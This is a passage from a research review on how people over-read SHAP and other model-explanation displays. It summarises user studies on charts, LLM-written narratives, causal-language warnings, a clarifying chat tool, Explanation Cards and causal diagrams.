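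For another group, the researchers suggest that the absence of high blood fats "validates" the absence of coronary artery disease, because the two conditions often occur together. That reason comes from medical knowledge, not from the grouping. Grouped bars may therefore lead readers to invent one story for each group instead of one for each feature. The researchers warn that their explanations are not causal claims about the process that produced the data.

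The meaning of a group also depends on how the software fills in missing features. The earlier model outputs feature 1 and ignores feature 2, which always equals feature 1. In the conditional version, knowing either feature or both raises the expected output by ½. The separate effects add up to 1 but the joint effect is ½, so the method can group the two features even though the model never uses feature 2.

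The method can also miss interactions that cancel out. In Fried's example with four contributions of zero, the graph in step 2 connects all the features. But the prediction, the baseline and every individual effect are 0, so keeping the features separate gets a perfect score. The reader sees four bars of zero, as with SHAP. Showing the graph next to the bars would reveal the interactions.

Xu and colleagues evaluated their explanations by calculation. They mixed the features of two cases to create a third, then used the explanations of the first two to predict the model's output for the third. On a credit dataset, iSHAP accounted for about 90% of the variation in the output, compared with 60–70% for SHAP and two other methods. Grouped explanations therefore contain more information about what happens when features change. The test didn't measure whether people would use that information correctly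 or draw fewer unsupported conclusions.

### Choosing a chart

SHAP software can draw the same contributions in several ways. A bar chart gives each feature a bar to the left or right of zero. A waterfall plot starts at the baseline and begins each bar where the last one ended, so the final bar reaches the prediction. A force plot puts all the contributions on one line, with the positive and negative ones meeting at the prediction. The waterfall and force plots make the sum rule visible, which might help readers see that each contribution is a share of the difference between the baseline and the prediction.

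Collaris, Liang and colleagues compared the three charts in two experiments with 546 people, all with at least a bachelor's degree (*Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, 2026). The model predicted house prices in Boston from 12 features. Each participant saw two of the three chart types, each explaining the price of a different house, and answered nine questions per chart.

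In the first experiment, with 267 participants, people answered about equally well with bar charts and waterfall plots, even on questions about adding up contributions. They did worse with force plots. On basic questions, such as which feature contributed most, the odds of a correct answer with force plots were about half those with bar charts. The gap was clearest among people who saw the force plot first.

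The researchers then redesigned the waterfall plot to run from top to bottom and moved the positive contributions in the force plot to the right. They tested the changes with 279 new participants and found no notable improvement from either. Participants' visual skills made no substantial difference in the combined data, and those who reported more knowledge of AI did slightly worse.

One question tested over-reading directly by asking what would happen to the predicted price if a certain feature increased. The correct answer was "You cannot tell", but 91% of participants said the price would rise or fall. Collaris and colleagues suspect that many relied on common sense, for example that more crime makes houses cheaper, and so confused causes in the world with the workings of the model.

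The 91% covers all the charts together, so it does not show which chart best prevented the mistake. But none of them can have been very successful, because at most 9% answered correctly. If the charts appeared equally often, even a chart that accounted for every correct answer would have had a success rate of only about 27%.

Some of the comprehension questions may even have rewarded over-reading. In one, participants were expected to add up contributions to find which features would put the price above a certain amount "if considered by the model". That works only if the features don't interact. In model A, adding feature 1's contribution of 37.5 to the baseline of 25 gives 62.5, but the expected output when only feature 1 is known is 50.

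### Comprehension, bias and trust

Better comprehension can make people trust a model less. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* with 818 people, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Participants saw seven loan decisions by a model that favoured men, approving loans for 24% of men and 1.4% of women in a test set.

The first part of the study compared six displays: SHAP's waterfall plot, SHAP's force plot, a LIME bar chart, ELI5 (a coloured table of contributions), Anchors (if-then rules), and curves like those in the interviews by Xuan and colleagues. The results table gives average scores, with higher numbers meaning more comprehension, perceived bias or trust.

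| Display | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Curves | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

People who understood a display better tended to trust the model less, mainly because they were more likely to notice its bias. Their distrust was appropriate, since the model was unfair. When the researchers replaced it with a fairer model, trust rose.

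In another experiment, the display's design also affected trust, though the model stayed the same. One version added curves that appeared when participants pointed at a feature, while the other removed the axes. People who saw the curves perceived slightly less bias and trusted the model slightly more. A designer could therefore make an unfair model look better by changing only the display.

Kaufman and colleagues tested comprehension, not over-reading. Their questions asked what the model had decided, which feature mattered most and which features pushed towards "yes" or "no". Curves are poorly suited to such questions because they show the effects of changing a feature, not its contribution. The researchers taught participants to judge a feature's importance by how much its curve moved, which is much the same inference that Xuan and colleagues had treated as over-reading.

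When the researchers added contributions to the curves, comprehension rose considerably, probably in part because the contributions supplied the answers to the questions. Designers who use only one chart therefore have to choose between answering what-if questions and showing contributions.

### Highlighted words

Displays for text models usually highlight each word, with stronger colour for a larger contribution. Irrelevant properties of the words can distort how readers judge these contributions. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues showed 50 people 150 sentences each from online reviews, with the words coloured at random. Participants rated how important one word in each sentence was to a model that was supposedly judging whether the review was positive.

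Colour had by far the strongest effect on the ratings, but ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters, possibly because a longer word has a larger coloured area. People also rated the same colour higher in shorter sentences and on words with strongly positive or negative meanings. They were partly rating what they would have found important themselves. For example, one participant gave a highlighted full stop only 3 out of 7 because they did not see why it would matter.

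Word length also affected ratings in a German fact-checking study with 25 people and in a third study with 60 people that used contributions from a real model. Most of the other effects appeared in only one or two studies. Schuff and colleagues report that bar charts removed the influence of word length, and that adjusting the colours made ratings change less over the course of the experiment.

These are mistakes about the size of a contribution, not conclusions that go beyond it. A bar chart can correct a reader's impression that a long word mattered more than a short one, but the study did not test whether it would also stop her from concluding that deleting the word would change the prediction.

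### Stories written by language models

A language model can turn SHAP values into a paragraph that people can read without learning a new kind of chart. *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 a description of the data, an explanation of SHAP, the prediction and a table of feature values and contributions, and asked for a plausible, fluent story about why the predictive model could have made that prediction. The story had to cover only the most important features, end with a summary and run to at most eight sentences.

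One story is about a student predicted to fail mathematics. It says that the student's health is poor, "which could be affecting their ability to focus on academics". The table contained a health rating and its contribution, but nothing about focus. GPT-4 added that mechanism, which the prompt had encouraged.

In a survey, 66 people without data science training judged the stories to be convincing interpretations of the predictions 93% of the time. Some complained that the stories covered too few features, so a short list does not always satisfy readers even when it is easy to read. Data scientists found the stories convincing in 78% of cases, but five of them objected that the stories made assumptions that might be wrong, and one described a story as "postulating beyond the facts".

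The researchers also tested comprehension. Each of 68 people answered four questions about credit decisions using stories and the same four using SHAP plots, with a different applicant each time.

| Question | Stories | SHAP plots |
|---|---|---|
| Which summary best describes the reasons for the assessment? | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| How would changes in two features probably affect the decision? | 64.7% | 48.5% |
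| Which statement matches the explanation? | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| What decision would you make? (share agreeing with the model) | 44.1% | 44.1% |

Participants did significantly better on the first two questions with the stories. But the second question asks about the effect of a change, which SHAP values do not show. Martens and colleagues checked the answers against the model's behaviour and gave a point for predicting the right direction. A test of over-reading would have counted those same answers as mistakes, because the correct reply would have been "cannot tell". The gain of 16 points may mean that stories help people guess correctly, make them more willing to guess, or both.

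*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) raises doubts about whether better writing leads to better judgements. The study tested narratives about a model that predicts a household's weekly electricity use. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, both wrote and read the narratives, so the results may not apply to people.

Narratives did not improve the language models' accuracy in any of the five experiments. In the first, the language models estimated how large the prediction error was. They were right 41.7% of the time with the SHAP values and the model's performance figures, and 39.2% when they also had a narrative, which was not a significant difference. Narratives also made the language models less likely to notice when inputs were unusual and predictions unreliable. Lukassen and colleagues report that narratives raised stated confidence, and that the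 presence of extra text mattered more than its content. In the first experiment, though, adding a narrative to the full set of data did not raise confidence significantly.

### What a checker can catch

Readers often invent a story if they aren't given one. A checked narrative might prevent worse guesses by giving readers the right numbers and leaving them less to fill in. A data scientist in the survey by Martens and colleagues also pointed out that checking a text is easier than writing one.

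But a narrative can also introduce an unsupported story that the reader would not have thought of. The story comes from the bank, in fluent sentences alongside correct numbers. How much checking reduces this risk depends on what the checker looks for.

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes one such checker. A language model reads the narrative and extracts the rank, sign and value stated for each of the four most important features. The system compares these with the SHAP output and sends any errors back for revision. This can catch mistakes like one in a loan narrative by GPT-4, which said that an applicant owned his home when the data listed him as a renter.

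It would not catch an invented reason. The earlier stories about monthly bills and redundancies contradict each other, but both would pass because they give the same ranks, signs and values.

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) used a stricter check. Their system writes about causal diagrams, or causal graphs. It first records the causal facts in an expert-reviewed graph and the results of changing a variable. It then writes either a direct text, which states the relationships, or a story with a fictional character, a goal and a sequence of events. The system checks both for wrong numbers or directions, missing facts and unsupported causal claims, and researchers also review the stories.

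In September 2026, the researchers randomly assigned 240 people in China to read either direct texts or stories about education and economic policy. Everyone saw the same graphs and answered the same six questions. Average accuracy was 87.9% with direct texts and 91.5% with stories. The main analysis did not establish a difference (odds ratio 1.55, 95% interval 0.34 to 7.10). Stories had a modest advantage in a second analysis, which averaged over participants differently.

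The advantage was clearest on questions about whether to hold an intermediate variable constant when measuring a total effect, where it was about nine percentage points. For example, if tutoring improves grades partly by encouraging students to study on their own, holding independent study constant would hide part of tutoring's effect. Stories also made people feel more present in the situation, but they did not increase trust.

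In a separate study, 24 people could switch between the graph, the direct text and the story. Most used the direct text to confirm details, such as whether an effect was positive or negative, and valued the story for explaining unfamiliar processes. Seven found that the story's characters and plot added distracting or irrelevant detail.

The experiment suggests that stories don't necessarily make people less accurate when the causal facts are available and the text sticks to them. But it measured how accurately people answered questions about a known causal graph, not whether they inferred more than an explanation supported. A feature attribution also provides much less information to check a story against. For the loan applicant, it would provide the prediction, the baseline, three feature values and three contributions, with no causal arrows between them, which is enough for a direct text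 that lists the numbers.

A story in the style of Deng and colleagues would also need a sequence of causes and effects, which the SHAP values don't contain. The direct text includes no invented causes, but it adds little to the chart, and readers can still infer causes from it.

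## Does it help to tell readers what an explanation cannot show?

A bank could warn readers under every SHAP chart that the chart does not show what would happen if a feature changed. Experiments suggest that such warnings help readers recognise an explanation's limits, especially if readers also get an explanation that answers their question. There is less evidence that they change what readers believe.

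### Warnings on research abstracts

The largest test of such warnings used research abstracts instead of feature attributions. The problem is similar, because readers may take a correlation reported in an abstract to mean that one thing causes the other. Calvin Isch, Duncan Watts and three colleagues published the test as *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences* in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. A 2026 Marginal Revolution blog post with the same title quotes the paper's abstract, and the news site Silicon Canals describes the experiment in detail.

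The researchers recruited 1,105 American adults with at least a bachelor's degree. Each person read one of 28 real abstracts, either in its original form or in one of three altered versions. The originals used causal language, although their data came from a single point in time and could not establish a cause. The table gives the share of people who used causal language when they summarised the study in their own words.

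| Version of the abstract | People | Causal summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 216 | 71.3% |
| Original with a note that the study could not establish causes by itself | 229 | 64.2% |
| Original with the note and feedback labelled as coming from an AI | 202 | 59.4% |
| Rewritten without causal language | 240 | 49.6% |

The note did not significantly reduce causal summaries, but the other two changes did. About half the people who read the rewritten abstract still added a causal claim it did not contain.

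The researchers also asked participants whether the study provided causal evidence. All three altered versions lowered agreement moderately, and the note worked about as well as the rewriting. But the average answer stayed on the "agree" side of the scale in every group.

Participants also answered a third question, about whether changing one of the variables would change the other. None of the altered versions significantly affected their answers. The warnings therefore changed people's judgments of the evidence but had no detectable effect on their beliefs about causes.

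That last result may be weak evidence about warnings. When a further 218 people gave their beliefs before and after reading an abstract, their beliefs changed only slightly, so a warning may have had little to undo. People may also have good reasons for a belief that a particular study doesn't prove. Similarly, an applicant may accept that her SHAP chart doesn't show the effect of a higher income and still expect a higher income to help. If that expectation comes from what she knows about lending, she is no longer over-reading the chart.

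Language models responded more strongly to the note. GPT-4.1 used causal language in 99.3% of its summaries of the original abstracts, but in 41.7% when the note was attached. In a follow-up with five models, asking for plain language led to more unhedged causal claims than the abstracts contained, while asking for caution brought the average down to 5.0%. A bank that uses a language model to explain SHAP values in simple terms should probably ask for caution too, although the study did not include SHAP values.

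### Refuting a mistaken belief

A note on an abstract tells readers that a conclusion is unsupported, but it doesn't give them a better one. Research on refutation texts suggests that readers need both. A refutation text states a common misconception, explains why it is wrong and gives the correct account, whereas an ordinary textbook passage might give only the correct account.

Xuan and colleagues draw on this research to explain why extra charts did not correct the mistakes in their nine interviews. According to one theory they cite, people can't erase something they have learned, but they are more likely to revise it if they have the old idea and a plausible alternative in mind at the same time. Xuan and colleagues also cite Rich and colleagues, who found that people revised misconceptions more successfully when they learned why a belief was wrong than when they learned only that it was.

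A refutation for the loan applicant might begin by stating the idea that her income's negative contribution means a higher income would raise her score. It would then explain that the chart compares her current income with other people's and does not show what her score would be if her income were higher. Finally, it would give her a curve of how her score changes as the income in her application rises.

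Xuan and colleagues built a chat tool, the Explanation Navigator, that gives corrections of this kind. The user looks at one explanation and types a question, and the tool then follows four steps:

1. It works out what the user wants to know.
2. It checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer that question.
3. If not, it tells the user why not.
4. It shows an explanation that can answer the question and says why this one is suitable.

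If the explanation on the screen is already sufficient, the tool skips the last two steps and answers from it.

The tool uses GPT-5.1 to interpret questions and write replies, but ordinary software calculates the charts. To write replies, the language model consults descriptions the researchers wrote in advance. These cover what each explanation is for, how the software produces it and which conclusions it can't support, including the common mistakes from the interviews. The researchers checked 100 of the questions users later typed and found the tool had chosen a suitable operation for 83. For the other 17, it may have answered the wrong question.

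### The Explanation Navigator experiment

In September 2026, Xuan and colleagues reported testing the tool on 316 people, most of whom knew little about AI. They used the six-feature credit model from the interviews. Half the participants saw SHAP charts, and half saw curves showing how an applicant's score changes with each feature.

The researchers divided each half at random into three groups of 51 to 54 people. The first group saw only the explanation and a short note on what it shows. The second could also use a version of the chat tool that stopped after the third step, so it disclosed the explanation's limits but did not offer another explanation. The third used the full tool.

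Everyone began by studying the explanations for two sample applicants. People with a chat tool had to ask it at least five questions about each applicant. The researchers then took the tool away and showed everyone the same type of explanation for two new applicants, with five questions about each:

- Which two features had the biggest impact on the score?
- Did the current value of a certain feature contribute positively or negatively?
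- Would the score be higher or lower if a certain feature increased and the others stayed the same?
- What could the applicant change to get a score of 50?
- Does a certain pattern hold for all applicants?

Every question included the option "cannot tell from this explanation". With SHAP charts, this was the correct answer to the last three questions. With curves, it was correct for the first two and the last. Each person therefore answered four in-scope and six out-of-scope questions.

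| Group | SHAP, in-scope | SHAP, out-of-scope | Curves, out-of-scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 67.6% | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Limits disclosed | 79.2% | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Limits disclosed and another explanation offered | 80.4% | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Without a chat tool, people who saw SHAP charts scored about as well as random guessing on the out-of-scope questions. Disclosing the limits raised their score by 21 points, and offering a suitable explanation raised it by another 16. Both gains were statistically significant, as were the corresponding gains for curves.

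Both chat tools helped people who saw SHAP charts answer the in-scope questions, and the difference between the two tools was not significant. Among people who saw curves, the full tool raised in-scope accuracy by 13.4 points compared with no tool.

The paper also reports overall accuracy for SHAP charts as 49.3% without a tool and 76.0% with the full tool. Both figures are about five points higher than the separate results imply, so the gain is nearly the same either way.

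### What the participants learned

The in-scope results are strong evidence that participants learned more than that "cannot tell" is often the right answer. Their accuracy on in-scope questions rose from 67.6% to 80.4% with the full tool. If the tool had only led them to replace some of their answers with "cannot tell", whatever the question, they would have had to replace about 52% of their other answers to raise the out-of-scope score from 28.7% to 65.7%. Doing the same on the in-scope questions would have cut accuracy to about 33%.

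They could still have learned which kinds of question to answer with "cannot tell" without understanding why. A SHAP chart could never answer a question about what to change, and the researchers had designed the tool around these kinds of question. The instructions for the chat suggested asking whether a better on-time payment rate would increase the applicant's score, which is very close to one of the test questions. A stricter test would include a kind of question the tool had never covered, such as whether two features interact.

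The tool was not the only difference between the groups. Chat users saw a page of instructions to find out what the explanation "can or cannot provide", which the group without a chat did not see. Chat users also spent longer on the study, averaging 15.7 minutes with the limited tool and 16.2 with the full one, compared with 10.1 for the group without a chat. The extra time and attention to limits could account for some of the improvement.

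These differences don't affect the comparison between the two chat tools, whose users had the same instructions and asked a similar number of questions (11.4 and 12.1 on average). The additional 16 points from offering a suitable explanation are therefore the most convincing result for SHAP charts. People also rated the full tool as more useful. Those who learned only about the limits of their SHAP chart rated the chart as less detailed than people without a tool did, perhaps because they were more aware of what it left out.

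Xuan and colleagues did not include a group that was offered a suitable explanation without being told about the limits of the first one. They left it out because a similar chatbot had failed to correct participants' mistakes in the interviews. But those participants had already defended their answers aloud, and a suitable explanation might correct many of these mistakes by itself for people who have not.

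The test came straight after the chat, so it can't show whether the improvement lasts. This matters because, according to the theory behind the tool, people keep their old ideas even after a correction. Every participant saw exactly six features. Someone who saw thirty might have many more questions, and the tool corrects a misunderstanding only if a question reveals it.

The abstract experiment suggests another reason for caution. Warnings there changed how people judged evidence, and the Navigator's test measured something similar, whether people recognised what a chart could support. It did not measure what people believed about the model or what advice they would have given an applicant. Even on this test, people who had used the full tool still missed about a third of the out-of-scope questions for SHAP charts.

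### Explanation Cards

With a chat tool, the user has to ask the right question. The Explanation Cards that Günther and colleagues proposed in 2026 instead come with the explanation and state which conclusions it supports. The model's provider has to work out these conclusions for each case, because the same reading of a SHAP value may be correct for one patient and wrong for another.

Their SHAP card is for the doctor whose 43-year-old patient has an age contribution of −0.22. It checks three conclusions that she might draw from this number and a plot of other patients' age contributions:

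- Stability: similar patients have similar age contributions.
- Extrapolation: a patient of 53 has an age contribution of zero, so this patient's predicted risk would be higher at 53.
- Monotonicity: the contributions rise with age, so the predicted risk rises with age.

To check these, the software finds the 50 patients most similar to this one. The card shows their age contributions, so the doctor can see whether the contributions are alike. It also shows a curve fitted to them, which estimates how the prediction changes with age.

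The software then tests that estimate on the model. For every patient in the group, it changes the age, keeps the other features fixed and records how much the prediction changes. Two dotted lines on the card mark the largest and smallest changes. If the lines are close together, the doctor can use the curve as an approximate guide to how age affects the prediction. If they are far apart, the curve is not a reliable guide, and the doctor can't safely extrapolate from it or assume that the prediction only rises or only falls with age.

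This check would distinguish models A and B, whose SHAP charts are identical when both features are "yes". Suppose all four combinations of the two features are equally common in the comparison group. In model A, feature 1 contributes +25 on average when it is "yes" and −25 when it is "no", so a reader might infer that switching it to "no" would lower the output by 50. The actual drop is 100 if feature 2 is "yes" and 0 if it is "no", so the dotted lines would be 100 points apart. In model B, a reader might infer a drop of 75 from the contributions, and the drop is 75 in every case.

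The readings about extrapolation and monotonicity hold exactly when the model is additive, with no interactions between its features. Günther and colleagues prove that a model is nearly additive within a group of similar cases if each feature's contribution depends little on the other features. Let ε be an upper limit on how much any feature's contribution varies, on average, among cases with the same value of that feature, measured as a variance. With d features, some additive model g then satisfies

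E[(f(X) − g(X))²] ≤ d²ε.

In model A, a "yes" contributes either 37.5 or 12.5, so the variance of its contribution is 12.5² = 156.25. The variance for a "no" is the same. With two features, the limit on the squared error is 4 × 156.25 = 625. The additive model in the theorem is wrong by 25 points in all four cases, so its squared error is 25² = 625, which equals the limit.

For the same ε, the limit is 100 times as large with twenty features as with two. The limit describes the worst case, in which all the features' errors point in the same direction, and the actual error may be much smaller. But the guarantee still weakens as features are added, unless each contribution also becomes less dependent on the others.

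Günther and colleagues have not tested the cards on people and leave this to future work. A doctor would have to read a separate plot for each feature, understand what the dotted lines mean, and decide how far apart is too far. The researchers acknowledge that their SHAP card is fairly technical and hope others will develop simpler ones.

Their card for a refused loan is easier to read. It advises an applicant to increase her savings to 100 Deutsche Marks and says this advice holds as long as she doesn't open a checking account. It also warns that a change in her job or number of dependants might alter the decision. This card accompanies a counterfactual, which already describes a change, so there is less to translate than with a SHAP card.

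Both cards are about the model. The doctor in the example wants to know whether to trust a prediction. A card with closely spaced lines would not show that ageing causes heart disease, and Günther and colleagues treat that conclusion as a separate misinterpretation.

The researchers suggest that cards could help providers meet the transparency rules of the EU's AI Act, which apply to many high-risk systems from December 2027. Those rules require that organisations using a system can interpret its output. Only a test with users could show whether a card enables them to do so.

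### Explaining an odd feature

In the Navigator experiment, 77.5% of the questions people typed into the chat tools were about something the on-screen explanation could not show. The instructions had encouraged such questions, but people also have good reasons to ask them. One approach is to provide the missing information before readers invent it.

Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, tried this with models that classify product reviews as positive or negative. Some words predicted a surprising sentiment. "Problems" predicted a positive review, because satisfied customers write phrases like "without any problems". "Fit" predicted a negative one, because customers tend to mention fit when a product doesn't fit.

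Each of the 300 participants judged four such words. For each one, they decided whether it was a sign of a positive or negative review, listed situations in which people would use it that way, and said whether the model should treat it as strong evidence. One group had no help. The other groups each saw a pie chart of how many reviews containing the word were positive, a set of example reviews, a list of typical phrases, or the pie chart with either the examples or the phrases.

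Without help, participants chose the right direction half the time, no better than guessing. The pie chart helped them choose correctly, but they struggled to think of suitable situations and did not find it significantly more understandable or trustworthy than no help. Those who saw both the phrases and the pie chart did better on all three tasks and trusted the model more.

None of the tools significantly raised participants' confidence in their answers. This is encouraging because, in earlier experiments, people who read too much into charts were often more confident than those who did not.

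Qu and colleagues counted a situation as valid if it involved product reviews, contained the word and fitted the direction that the participant had chosen. A participant could therefore choose the wrong direction and still list valid situations. The study also used the coefficients of simple models instead of SHAP values. The researchers selected words that really helped the models predict, so the study can't show whether the tools would help people notice a word that a model had learned to use by mistake.

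The method may also be harder to apply to data other than text. Anyone who reads "without any problems" can see why "problems" appears in positive reviews. Examples of past borrowers might show that people with low incomes repaid less often, but not whether the cause was low pay or insecure work.

Giving a reason can even create a new misunderstanding. *Explanation of observational data engenders a causal belief about smoking and cancer* (2018) reports that explaining an association can lead people to believe it is causal. For example, another odd feature that Qu and colleagues mention is asthma, which a medical model linked to a lower risk of death from pneumonia. A plausible reason for that link could persuade readers that asthma protects patients. The word "problems" carries less risk, because nobody is likely to think that it makes customers happy.

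### Showing a causal model instead

If readers want to know about causes, a designer could show them a causal model. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) does this for programs that play MicroRTS, a small strategy game in which two sides gather resources, build units and attack each other.

The features are the numbers of each type of unit. For every pair of features, the system uses recorded games to estimate how having more of one unit affects the next change in the number of the other, holding the other features fixed. If nearly all the estimates have the same sign, it draws an arrow. In one position, the arrows run from the blue side's barracks to its long-range units, and from those to a smaller number of heavy units on the red side. A viewer can read this as a strategy of building barracks to produce units that destroy the enemy's heavy units.

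Eight experienced strategy-game players looked at positions and predicted what would happen a few steps later. Each player answered different questions with the causal model and with SHAP values. All eight answers were correct with the causal model, and four of eight were correct with SHAP.

These totals suggest that each player answered one question of each kind. If so, four players did better with the causal model and four did equally well with both methods. All four differences would favour the same method by chance one time in eight. Zhang and colleagues call the study exploratory and say they did not design it for statistical comparisons.

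Players with SHAP values could also look back at earlier positions, but those with the causal model could not. Looking back might have helped or distracted the SHAP group, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the causal model.

SHAP values also don't show what will happen next in a game, so the comparison tests whether people do better with an explanation that suits their question. The Navigator experiment tested this with far more people. The comparison does not show whether the players who answered incorrectly had read too much into the SHAP values or were guessing.

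Readers can misunderstand a causal diagram too. One player struggled to understand negative arrows running in both directions between two types of unit. After the experimenter clarified them, the player recognised that the arrows represented a trade-off, since producing more of one unit leaves less for the other.

Another player said the arrows made them feel "more confident in predicting the agent's next moves". That confidence is justified only if the arrows are right. The system learns them from recorded games, on the assumption that its features include everything relevant, so a common cause missing from those features could produce a false arrow. A reader could then interpret the diagram correctly and still tell a false causal story, because the diagram itself is wrong.

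Longer feature lists are also a problem for this approach. Every feature could have an arrow to every other, so six features allow 30 arrows and thirty allow 870. Zhang and colleagues draw only the arrows that pass their test, but they say displaying hundreds of variables remains difficult.
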